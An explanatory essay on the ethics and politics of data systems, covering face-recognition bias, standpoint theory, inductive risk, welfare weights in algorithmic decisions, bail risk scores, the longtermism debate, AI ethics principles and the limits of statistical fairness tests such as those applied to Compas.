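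At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives. But it found the right person in 91.9% of searches, compared with 99.9% when the testers applied no threshold. The rate was lowest for Black people, at 87%.

Better software exists. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the Idemia algorithm the Home Office intends for a new national service found everyone it should have, with no false positives for any group, over a range of thresholds. The Home Office has also bought a replacement for the older police software. In the meantime it relied on trained staff to check each match by eye and look for other evidence. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know they had to make these checks, and that the algorithm then in use still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more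 often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian story.

Human checks on face recognition matches have failed in the United States too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

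### Which complaints engineers accept

People listened to *Gender Shades* partly because it expressed a complaint as error rates. Widder (2024) notes in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that witnesses have cited *Gender Shades* before the US Congress. Widder wanted to know which kinds of ethical claim people who build technology treat as legitimate, and interviewed 75 of them between 2021 and 2023. They included researchers, company developers, open-source contributors and some activists, mostly in North America and Europe. Fifty-seven were men, 13 were women, four were non-binary and one did not answer.

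Many of them regarded ethics as a chore that came with releasing a product. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release steps once and then had to do them every time. Others tried to raise the status of ethics by making it look more like engineering. One engineer disliked model cards, the short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, because two people might fill them in differently. His team was writing software to fill them in automatically. Widder thinks such disagreement is useful and that using a tool to remove it also removes the discussion.

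Personal experience carried less weight. A woman of colour working on virtual reality found that the software gave her white hands. She asked her team to let users choose the skin colour of their virtual hands, and to support people who have only one hand. She did not press the point because colleagues might attribute it to her being "a unique person". The team told her nobody had asked for the features, and then made the hands grey.

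Widder takes this as a case of colleagues dismissing a claim because it came from someone's own experience, but the case doesn't fully fit that reading. She had first cited research papers and the prospect of more customers, the sort of evidence Widder thinks companies respect, and that failed too. The team may have refused to spend money on something no paying customer had requested. Widder also doesn't report how often each kind of claim succeeded, and recruited partly through participants' contacts, so the interviews are better evidence that this happens than of how common it is.

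Widder proposes that engineers keep measuring but adopt "humble technical practices", meaning that they state plainly what the measurements can't show.

### If every view is partial, why prefer one?

If all views are biased, bias can't be what is wrong with the dominant view, and there seems to be no reason to prefer another. The philosopher Louise Antony called this problem the bias paradox.

The paradox depends on treating all partial views as equally unreliable, and both Haraway and Harding deny that they are. Harding lists theories she considers plainly false, including the old idea that a woman's womb wanders around her body when she studies mathematics. For her, a starting point is better if it leads to more critical questions about what everyone takes for granted. Antony's own answer was that we should investigate which biases lead towards the truth and which lead away from it.

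*Gender Shades* shows how this can work, because readers can accept that the software failed on darker-skinned women without sharing the researchers' social position or trusting them. But this defence relies on ordinary testing that people in any position can repeat, so a critic can ask what standpoint theory adds. Harding considers this objection herself, asking why we should not keep defining objectivity as neutrality between values and just extend scientific method to the choice of questions. She replies that this would wrongly suggest that results can be independent of their place in history and that only false beliefs have social causes. The two sides disagree seriously about what knowledge is, but they would give a team planning an audit much the same advice, which is to ask who chose the categories and who might have chosen others.

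### Values and thresholds

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values may guide which questions scientists ask and how people use the answers, but must not affect how scientists judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Someone who holds this ideal can accept nearly everything Harding says about where questions come from, so the dispute is over how scientists test conclusions against the evidence.

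The main argument against the ideal of value-free science concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug is safe needs more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide.

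In the British face-recognition test, a threshold of 0.9 protects innocent people whose custody photographs resemble a suspect's, but it also lets more suspects go unidentified. No measurement can settle how many missed suspects are worth one false match. The laboratory did roughly what Jeffrey recommends and published results at both thresholds. The choice was then up to the authorities. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

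But the testers couldn't avoid such choices altogether. They ran many comparisons between groups, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck. The usual correction would have raised the chance of overlooking a real difference. The National Physical Laboratory decided it wasn't needed, so the statistical analysis itself included a judgement about which mistake matters more.

The argument from inductive risk gives values a limited role. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived it in 2000, allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to count as evidence themselves, so wanting to find bias is not a reason to believe it is there. The argument also doesn't establish whose values should determine how much evidence is enough. Giving Black women a larger say in that than police forces requires a separate argument about fairness or democracy.

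### Who speaks for a group

Marginalised people disagree with one another. Harding accepts this and writes that there is no typical woman's life to start from, and that the lives of rich and poor women, or of European and African women, are partly in conflict. She proposes starting research from many different lives. This works reasonably well for choosing research questions, because researchers can investigate questions from people who oppose each other. It works less well for making decisions. Some Black Americans may want police software to recognise their faces more accurately, while others may want the police not to have it. Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science gives decisions to marginalised people, so it needs a way to settle such disputes, which Harding's theory doesn't provide.

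The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a related criticism in the 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to a common way of applying them, which is to defer to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Universities, companies and conferences select who gets in, so a Black professor asked to speak for a marginalised group at a seminar is usually much better off than most of that group. Deference then gives more attention and authority to people who already had some, and nothing to those outside the room. Táíwò calls this elite capture, in which a well-placed few control resources or attention meant for many.

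Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people much, and thinks deference lets others avoid forming their own judgements. Táíwò instead proposes building things that change people's circumstances. Residents of Flint, Michigan, for example, needed the lead removed from their water more than they needed respectful listeners, and they worked with scientists to prove it was there.

In one of Widder's interviews, a participant complained that a discussion of AI ethics left out a street juice vendor who had lost their livelihood to delivery apps. She was right to raise this, and she may have been the only person there who would have done so. But the vendor was not there and might have described the problem differently.

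Harding could reply that she never advised deference. She thinks a standpoint takes work to achieve, that men can and must produce feminist knowledge, and that members of dominant groups should educate themselves as well as listen. The criticism applies more strongly to organisations that hire or consult a few people from a minoritised group and consider the matter settled. These people may notice errors that their colleagues miss, but they have no mandate to decide for the rest of the group.

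## Why not aim for the greatest total benefit?

When people disagree about who should speak for a group, one option is to choose whatever gives everyone affected by a data system the largest total benefit, after subtracting the harms. This utilitarian approach counts everyone's gains and losses equally, so a night cleaner's loss matters as much as an executive's loss of the same size, even if only the executive has access to officials. It also makes people count the harm done by leaving things as they are, which is easy to forget when they are criticizing a new system.

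### The cost of leaving bail to judges

American judges decide which defendants to hold in jail before trial. According to a paper co-written by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail to appear for trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of their 2017 working paper by the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, gives two projections. If courts jailed as many people as before but let the model choose them, failures to appear would fall by 24.7% and all other types of crime by 11.1%. Alternatively, courts could jail 42.0% fewer people awaiting trial and keep failures to appear at the existing rate.

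Nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have missed court if released, so researchers estimate it from people judges released. Judges also often override risk scores. But even if courts achieved only half the projected reduction, 210 of those 1,000 people would be free. A utilitarian can fairly ask an opponent of the algorithm what justifies keeping them in jail.

### Three bus plans

Aiming for the greatest total benefit is harder to accept when a plan helps many people a little and hurts a few people a lot. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to plan bus routes for 900 daytime riders and 100 night workers, and has three plans to choose from.

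| Plan | Each daytime rider | Each night worker | Total | Who can overturn the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −10 | +800 | The city |
| B | 0 | +5 | +500 | The city |
| C | 0 | +5 | +500 | The night workers, who also control the data |

Plan A has the largest total, a net gain of 800, because the daytime riders gain 1,800 and the night workers lose 1,000. If each night worker's welfare counts w times as much as a daytime rider's, Plan A is worth 1,800 − 1,000w and Plan B is worth 500w. The two are equal when w is 1.2, so Plan B is worth more when a night worker's welfare counts over 20% more than a daytime rider's.

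A utilitarian may be able to justify that 20%. If the units are dollars, an extra one probably does more good for someone who has few of them, which economists call diminishing marginal benefit. Suppose welfare rises with the square root of income. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to that square root, so w passes 1.2 once daytime riders earn more than 1.44 times as much as night workers. A gap of that size wouldn't be surprising. If the units already measure welfare, though, they include this effect, and extra weight for the night workers has to come from a different moral view, prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

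An economist might still defend Plan A. If the units are money, the city could take 1,500 of the daytime riders' gain and pay each night worker 15. Each worker would end up 5 ahead, as under B, and the daytime riders would share the remaining 300. Nobody would be worse off than under B, and some would be better off. But A has the larger total whether or not the city makes the payment, and the night workers have no way to insist on it.

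Under Plan C they do. Its payoffs are the same as B's, so no formula based only on payoffs can rank one above the other, however much weight it gives the night workers. Caring about the worst off is enough to prefer B to A, but anyone who prefers C to B must also care about who has control, either for its own sake or because of what might happen later.

### Working backwards from a decision

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe express these distinctions mathematically in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They begin with a decision-maker, such as an employer, who selects people by predicted "merit". Merit means whatever the decision-maker wants, such as productivity. The people selected or rejected care about something else, such as income, which Kasy and Abebe call the "outcome".

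Under a common fairness test, hiring is fair if the people selected from each group have the same average merit. If merit is a yes-or-no quality, an employer who can predict it perfectly and hires purely for profit will always pass, however unequal the resulting incomes are and whatever caused the differences in merit.

An equality test instead measures how the algorithm changes outcomes across the whole population, including people who never applied. Kasy and Abebe call this perspective consequentialist, and a utilitarian can use it with few changes. The user chooses "welfare weights", which set how much a small improvement for each person is worth. Equal weights give the ordinary average, while weights that fall as income rises favour the poor, as in the bus example.

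On power, Kasy and Abebe ask who gets to choose the objective. They offer a way to measure the result by starting with a policy and working out which welfare weights would make it the best one, whereas economists normally start with the weights and work out the best policy. A decision-maker with given weights should treat a person when that person's weight multiplied by the expected benefit is greater than the cost. So the weight must be above cost divided by benefit for anyone who gets the treatment, and below it for anyone who doesn't.

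Suppose a place on a medical programme costs 10 units and would bring 5 units of benefit to each patient in one group and 20 to each patient in another. The hospital admits only the first group. This decision makes sense only if the hospital gives benefits to the first group a weight above 2 (10 ÷ 5) and benefits to the second a weight below 0.5 (10 ÷ 20). It is acting as if a patient in the first group mattered more than four times as much as one in the second. Kasy and Abebe describe these implied weights as "one measure of the effective social power" of different people.

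The implied weights are those that would justify a decision, whether or not anyone had them in mind. The health algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied implied a lower weight for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, although its developer had only set out to predict spending. The weights therefore can't show whether a decision came from a mistake or from prejudice. They also can't distinguish Plan B from Plan C, because both plans send the same buses down the same streets. The method can show whose interests a decision serves, but finding out who could change the decision takes a different kind of investigation.

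Kasy and Abebe also tested the conflict between fairness and equality on data from Compas, a risk score used in American courts. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical sets. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. In the other, they gave the maximum score to everyone who went on to reoffend within two years and the minimum to everyone else. They then estimated how long defendants would have spent in jail.

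| Scenario | High scorers who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Spread of jail time across the middle half of defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 days |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 days |

Each row does better on the fairness test than the one before, because the two groups' reoffending rates get closer. But jail time becomes more unequal. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races also increases at each step, which is only partly right. The gap in average jail time grows from about 12 days to 23.5 when the racial adjustment is dropped, then stays almost the same under perfect prediction. The estimates also assume that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which Kasy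 and Abebe admit is a strong assumption.

A utilitarian would also object that the comparison counts defendants' days in jail but leaves out the victims of any crimes they commit. The method could include victims, but somebody has to choose the outcomes and the population before the mathematics starts. Kasy and Abebe list this choice as the first step of an audit.

### Who sets the objective

Kasy extended the argument in a 2025 book, *The Means of Prediction*. In a brief about the book, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026), he defines AI as systems that maximise a measurable objective. He thinks most controversies over AI come from the choice of objective rather than from technical failures. For example, a social media company's algorithm may be very good at keeping users engaged, which is exactly what the company wanted. Whoever controls the data, computing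 power, expertise and energy, which Kasy calls the means of prediction, chooses the objective.

He doesn't think personal privacy rights can change this. A health insurer could collect medical records under a strict mathematical guarantee that nobody can tell whether any particular person's record is in the data. It could still learn which publicly available characteristics predict a disease and refuse cover to everyone who has them. Even those who kept their own records private would lose cover, because the insurer learned the pattern from other people.

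Kasy therefore wants people affected by an algorithm to have a collective say in its objective. One of his proposals is sortition, in which a randomly selected group meets, learns about the problem and decides, much as a jury does. Another is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on an issue or hand their vote to someone they trust.

These proposals wouldn't necessarily produce Plan C. A representative jury of 20 bus riders would have about 18 daytime riders and two night workers. If everyone voted for their own convenience, Plan A would win easily. Kasy hopes that discussion would lead people to consider more than their own interests, and it might. But under Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science, marginalised people make the decision rather than everyone having an equal say, and in this example that could produce the opposite result.

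In a review of Kasy's book, the MIT economist David Autor (2026) calls its central idea "almost self-evidently correct". He particularly likes Kasy's comparison to enclosure, the conversion of common farmland into private property. Enclosure made farming more productive but small farmers poorer, so it might well have passed a test of total benefit. Autor also points out that Kasy doesn't fully answer whether his case is specific to AI or applies to any concentrated corporate power. If it applies more broadly, the remedy may be ordinary competition or labour law, with little need for new institutions to govern algorithms.

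Utilitarians can accept much of this by treating power as a means to welfare. In the bus example, giving each night worker a weight of 2 makes Plan A worth −200 and Plan B worth 1,000. If there is a 25% chance that the city will later switch from B to A, B's expected value falls to 700. A veto for the night workers would prevent the switch, so it is worth 300 minus the cost of running it.

With equal weights, the same veto looks harmful because the workers could use it to block the plan with the largest total. They might instead use it to bargain, and agree to Plan A once the city had paid them their 15 each. A utilitarian can therefore have good reasons to give people power, but those reasons depend on forecasts of what each side will do. If the city were certain to keep Plan B, a utilitarian would have no reason to pay for C. Someone who follows Monroe-White's definition would still want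 C, and would need an argument about what makes power legitimate.

### Is a modest improvement enough?

Many data scientists don't think about total benefit in such detail. They want their work to do some good, and would rather improve things a little than argue about the ideal society. Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, criticizes this attitude in *Data Science as Political Action*, an essay first posted in 2018 and later revised for a 2021 journal issue, *Technology Ethics in Action*. He argues that data scientists are political actors, because their tools help decide who gets a job offer or where police patrol, and that those who try to stay neutral end up supporting the status quo.

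One of his examples, from the historian Peter Norton, resembles the bus problem. When cars caused chaos in American cities in the 1920s, officials turned to traffic engineers as disinterested experts. The engineers assumed that efficient traffic was good for everyone and timed the signals to keep cars moving, which helped turn streets into places where pedestrians didn't belong. Any timing would have favoured somebody, so the engineers had to choose whom to favour, but they could have done so openly.

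Green finds the same vagueness in projects labelled "data science for social good". Some researchers use the label for work that holds police to account, and others for work that helps police classify gang crimes. The only definition of "social good" he could find was on a financial education website, which called it "something that benefits the largest number of people in the largest possible way". This utilitarian-sounding definition doesn't help with a case like the buses, where the plan that benefits the most people seriously harms the rest.

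Green's main argument against settling for modest improvement is based on a distinction from the social philosopher André Gorz. A "reformist" reform works within the limits of an existing system. A "non-reformist" reform may be just as small, but its designers start from what people need and choose a step toward it. Green compares a strategy of only reformist reforms to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step with the biggest immediate gain. Such an algorithm can stop at a result that no single step would improve, even if a much better one is possible.

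Green's main example is bail. He accepts that risk scores might improve decisions about whom to jail before trial, but thinks they also make pretrial detention look more legitimate. Another reform is to end cash bail and pretrial detention, and he cites surveys in which the public supported this. He says data scientists should compare an algorithm with such reforms as well as with the status quo.

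The comparison is a good idea, but it may not support Green's position. Suppose again that 1,000 people are in jail awaiting trial, and that adopting the algorithm would free 420 of them, while a successful campaign to end pretrial detention would free them all. If adopting the algorithm made the campaign certain to fail, rejecting it would free more people on average only if the campaign would otherwise have had a better than 42% chance of success. If adopting the algorithm cut the campaign's chances from 50% to 25%, an average of 435 people would remain in jail with the algorithm and 500 without it. These figures leave out missed court dates and crimes. They also leave out the time people spend in jail during the campaign, which makes rejecting the algorithm look better than it is.

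Whether small reforms make large ones less likely is a factual question, and Green doesn't estimate the effect, which probably varies. A court that buys risk-scoring software may become attached to it, but a court that releases 42% of its detainees without more people missing trial has produced good evidence that it was jailing too many people.

Green isn't asking anyone to wait for a perfect society, and ending cash bail is itself an incremental change. He also says he doesn't want to discourage data scientists from working on social problems. His latest book, *Algorithmic Realism* (Green, 2026), gives them a step-by-step guide to work that promotes social justice. Still, someone who takes only his essay's criticisms seriously could spend years objecting to imperfect tools while judges continue to jail low-risk people. The correction to the health algorithm was reformist, and refusing it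 until patients had control would have left sick people without nurses.

### Future people and present harms

Utilitarian calculations become much stranger when they include people who don't exist yet. Longtermists believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. By that arithmetic, a very small reduction in the risk could outweigh nearly any harm that a hiring tool or a benefits algorithm does today. Many longtermists think AI is the leading source of extinction risk this century.

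Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised this way of thinking in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-level abilities, rests on values that go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. In their view, this has produced systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

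*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarises a related charge from critics of extinction-risk research, who say that elites worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would affect them.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan doubts that the acronym is useful or informative. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The argument from history is also weak by itself. Galton, Pearson and Fisher were eugenicists too, yet Obermeyer's team exposed racial bias using the statistics those three helped to found. An idea's history is a good reason to look for prejudices that came with it, but we can't use it to determine whether AI might kill everyone, including minoritised people.

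A more direct objection is to question the probabilities. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the leading arguments for AI extinction risk make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. If a safety project reduces the risk by one in a billion instead of one in a million, it saves on average a thousand of the trillion future people instead of a million. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities.

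Some critics mainly object that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that most arguments against the focus on extinction have appeared in the media, and that very few academic publications develop them rigorously. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and want governments to concentrate on holding the developers and users of AI to account.

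The two sides are closer on concentrated power than their arguments about eugenics suggest. Kasy, who rejects the extinction story, warns of AI systems that rule in the interests of a small oligarchy. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's plans for AI disenfranchise much of the public whether or not the technology works. On the other side, Keep The Future Human, an essay against building uncontrollable AGI, calls concentration of power "a real concern". It recommends "tool" AI that people can manage, which is similar to what Gebru and Torres want.

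The cost of the largest systems adds to the worry. According to *All Watched Over* (2026), a July essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, AI systems are getting bigger and more expensive, so the few organisations that can afford them may capture all the economic value they create. The essay adds that the United States is falling behind in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

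## What do these critics find missing in ethical principles and fairness tests?

Organisations that build or buy AI systems can publish ethical principles and run statistical tests to check that a system treats different groups fairly. Critics in feminist and emancipatory data work argue that an organisation can do both and still give the people it has power over no say.

### Five principles, four of them from medicine

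Under the principle-based approach, people judge a data system by a list of general principles. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent lists, including a declaration from the University of Montreal and a code proposed by a committee of the British House of Lords. They sorted the 47 principles on these lists into five:

- Beneficence: AI should do good, for people and for the planet.
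- Non-maleficence: it should not do harm, for example by invading privacy.
- Autonomy: people should choose which decisions to hand to a machine, and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
- Justice: everyone should share in the benefits, without unfair discrimination.
- Explicability: someone should be able to explain how the system works, and someone should be responsible for it.

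The first four have long been the core principles of bioethics. Floridi and Cowls added explicability because people need to understand a system to judge whether it does good or harm and to know whom to blame. They also address power, noting that a small fraction of humanity is building technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else. But their principle of autonomy mostly concerns how much people should hand over to machines, and it doesn't settle which people should make that choice.

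In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues counted the principles in 84 sets of AI guidelines. Transparency came up in 73, justice or fairness in 68, privacy in 47, and freedom or autonomy in 34. Only six mentioned solidarity, which could mean sharing the gains from AI with people who lose their jobs to it. These counts show which words are popular, but Floridi and Cowls found that different documents often used similar words to mean different things.

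Reviewers who define justice differently can reach opposite decisions about the same algorithm. A reviewer who defined justice as equal help for equally ill patients would have had a reason to reject the health algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied, but one who defined it as equal accuracy would have approved it, because it predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients.

### Why principles work better for doctors

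Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that the principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A technology company's main duty is to its shareholders, and the person its algorithm scores may not even be a customer.

Medicine also has a long history of failures that changed its rules. In the Tuskegee study, US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Abuses like this led to a federal law on research in 1974 and a statement of ethical principles in 1978. Hospitals have ethics committees to apply such principles to hard cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose their licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually keep working.

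Mittelstadt also thinks the principles are too vague to guide anyone. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because reasonable people understand them differently, depending on their wider political and moral beliefs. Companies can therefore agree that AI should be fair without agreeing on anything an engineer should do. Their agreement on the word also doesn't justify the rules people later derive from it, so each step from principle to rule to technical requirement needs its own argument.

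There is fairly strong evidence that ethics codes do little unless they are enforced. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ethics code of a major computing association had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

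That is a case for enforcing principles rather than abandoning them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit their own systems before release, using their published principles as the standard. An auditor could then at least report that a product breaks one of the company's promises. But the company would still choose the promises and employ the auditor, so Mittelstadt also wants outside pressure, including licences for people who develop high-risk systems such as face recognition for the police. The European Union's AI Act has since made some of the familiar principles legal duties, so the objection that enforcement is weak applies less widely than it did in 2019.

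Some critics also suspect that companies publish principles to avoid laws. Mittelstadt finds this hard to dismiss, because a company's promise to regulate itself gives politicians a reason not to regulate it. In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) describes a related practice he calls "ethics washing", in which companies pay philosophers for guidelines and toolkits. He thinks this spares the development team from thinking about ethics, while nobody questions whether the product should exist.

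It is hard to know how often ethical promises delay legislation, because proving it would require showing that legislators would have acted sooner without them. Companies can use the language of power in the same way. The Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, had already promised that AI would "benefit and empower as many people as possible" in one of the lists of principles that Floridi and Cowls studied.

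### What a fairness test measures

Fairness tests are much more precise than principles. One common test compares false positive rates. For a tool that predicts reoffending, a false positive is someone the tool flags as high risk who doesn't go on to reoffend. If FP is the number of false positives and TN is the number of people the tool correctly rates as low risk, then:

false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

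The tool passes if this rate is the same in every group. Compas, a risk score used in American courts, failed when the news organisation ProPublica tested it on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. According to figures Mühlhoff reproduces, its false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it rated low risk, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

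Compas came much closer to passing another fairness test. The figures from Kasy and Abebe showed that similar shares of the Black and white defendants it flagged went on to reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained in 2017 why a tool like this generally can't pass every fairness test at once.

Suppose that in a group of N people a share p reoffend, and the tool misses a share m of them. It then correctly flags (1 − m)pN people. If a share v of everyone it flags reoffends, there are (1 − v)/v false positives for each correct flag. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives:

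false positive rate = (1 − m) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If v is 60% and m is 30% in both groups, the false positive rate is 47% in a group where half the people reoffend and 31% in a group where 40% do. As long as the tool makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates, making some of these measures equal makes others unequal. Somebody has to choose which measure matters most, and the formula doesn't determine who.

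### The goal and the groups

A fairness test also doesn't assess the institution's goal. Someone who calculates a false positive rate for Compas accepts, at least for the calculation, that a court should sort people by their risk of reoffending.

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on algorithmic fairness has several other limits because it repeats habits of thought from American antidiscrimination law and politics. One such habit is the search for "bad actors". *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* gives an example from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. In the early 1970s, New York built a computerised welfare system on the assumption that discrimination came from prejudiced individuals. D'Ignazio and Klein point out that such systems often used rigid criteria in place of social workers, many of them women of colour who could be flexible and listen. This removed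 a possible source of bias, but claimants also lost someone they could reason with.

Hoffmann also objects to considering one kind of disadvantage at a time. A tool could have a false positive rate of 30% for Black women and white men, and 10% for Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 20% for Black people, white people, women and men. The tool would pass separate fairness tests for race and sex, even though its false positive rate is three times as high for Black women as for Black men.

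Engineers can fix this particular problem by testing the combinations, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*, but they soon run into the small samples that weakened Moore's case against Hughes Helicopters. Two sexes, six racial categories, four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 96 groups. A sample the size of ProPublica's would give about 75 people per group. If half of each group did not reoffend, a measured false positive rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

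Hoffmann also argues that fairness tests concentrate on a small set of goods. These tests can easily count who gets a job, a loan or bail, but are much harder to apply to other harms. For example, Maria is nearly always the struggling student in the chatbot stories, but nobody in those stories applied for anything, so there is no decision to test.

### When a tool passes and people still object

Suppose a court uses a risk tool on two groups of 1,000 defendants who behave identically, with 500 people in each group committing another offence. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods heavily and catch all 500 reoffenders there, but they catch only 250 in Group B's neighbourhoods. The tool's makers have no record of the offences that police missed, so they count only people who were rearrested as reoffenders.

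| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 500 |
| People police rearrest | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested people the tool had flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Other people the tool had flagged | 100 | 150 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 150 ÷ 750 = 20% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 50 ÷ 250 = 20% |
| Total flagged | 500 | 350 |

Both of the tool's error rates are the same for the two groups, but it flags 150 more people from Group A. The true error rates aren't equal either. If the tool flags 20% of Group B's uncaught offenders, as it does with everyone else police don't rearrest, it flags 50 of them. It also flags 200 of those police catch, for a total of 250 of Group B's 500 reoffenders. So it misses half of the reoffenders in Group B and only a fifth of those in Group A. *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* quotes a similar complaint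 about Compas from Surya Mattu, who worked on the ProPublica investigation. Mattu said the company had not allowed for Black Americans being more likely to be arrested whether or not they have committed a crime.

The fault here lies in the arrest data, as a defender of fairness tests could point out, and better records would fix this version of the problem, much as a better label reduced the bias in the health algorithm. But Mühlhoff would still reject the tool even if the records were perfect and the error rates really were equal.

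Mühlhoff calls unequal error rates "second-degree bias". He uses "first-degree bias" to mean that even accurate scores will be higher for Black defendants, because the risk of reoffending depends partly on poverty, unemployment, trauma and experiences of discrimination. Compas, for instance, uses answers to 137 questions, including whether a single mother raised the defendant and whether the defendant's friends have been arrested. D'Ignazio and Klein note that a prosecutor could not use a family's criminal record as evidence that someone committed a crime. Mühlhoff thinks that courts should abandon such tools, and that a researcher who only reports their unequal errors is finding bugs for the manufacturer for free.

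The argument shows that equal errors don't make a purpose acceptable, but it is weaker against the tool in particular. Judges also try to guess who will reoffend, often inconsistently, and would continue to without the software, so an objection to locking people up because of a forecast applies to them as well. Mühlhoff also writes that the intentions behind Compas are racially biased, but unequal scores aren't evidence of anyone's intentions.

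His other point, which is practical and harder to answer, is that once a powerful institution acts on its predictions, it stops collecting much of the evidence that would expose one kind of error. If a court wrongly releases someone, that person may be arrested again and the mistake enters the data, but someone wrongly jailed has no chance to show that they would have stayed out of trouble. Likewise, an employer learns which new hires do badly but not which rejected applicants would have done well.

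### Asking how a system shifts power

In 2020 the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, a co-author of the study of values in machine-learning papers, published an article in *Nature* urging people to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. Kalluri objects that "good" and "fair" can be made to fit almost any system. For example, an employer could use software to predict which employees will join a union. The software might be equally accurate for every race and sex, and the employer might sincerely believe that the company is better off without a union. Anyone who asks how the software shifts power will see that it gives the employer more power over its workers.

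*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) summarises the argument that genuine ethical work brings concrete material change for the most marginalised people and moves power from the most to the least powerful. This standard is much more demanding than avoiding harm, because a system that left every group where it was would fail to meet it.

D'Ignazio and Klein's chart in *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach* applies the same idea to six pairs of concepts. The left column below lists the concepts they say "secure power", and the middle column lists those they say "challenge power". The right column shows what each change adds.

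| Secures power | Challenges power | What the change adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice | How society is arranged, as well as how individuals behave |
| Bias | Oppression | The history that produced a skewed result |
| Fairness | Equity | Past disadvantage, as well as present treatment |
| Accountability | Co-liberation | A shared interest in changing the system, beyond finding someone to answer for it |
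| Transparency | Reflexivity | The makers' responsibility for their own social position, as well as openness about methods |
| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture and context | Why the data are unequal in the first place |

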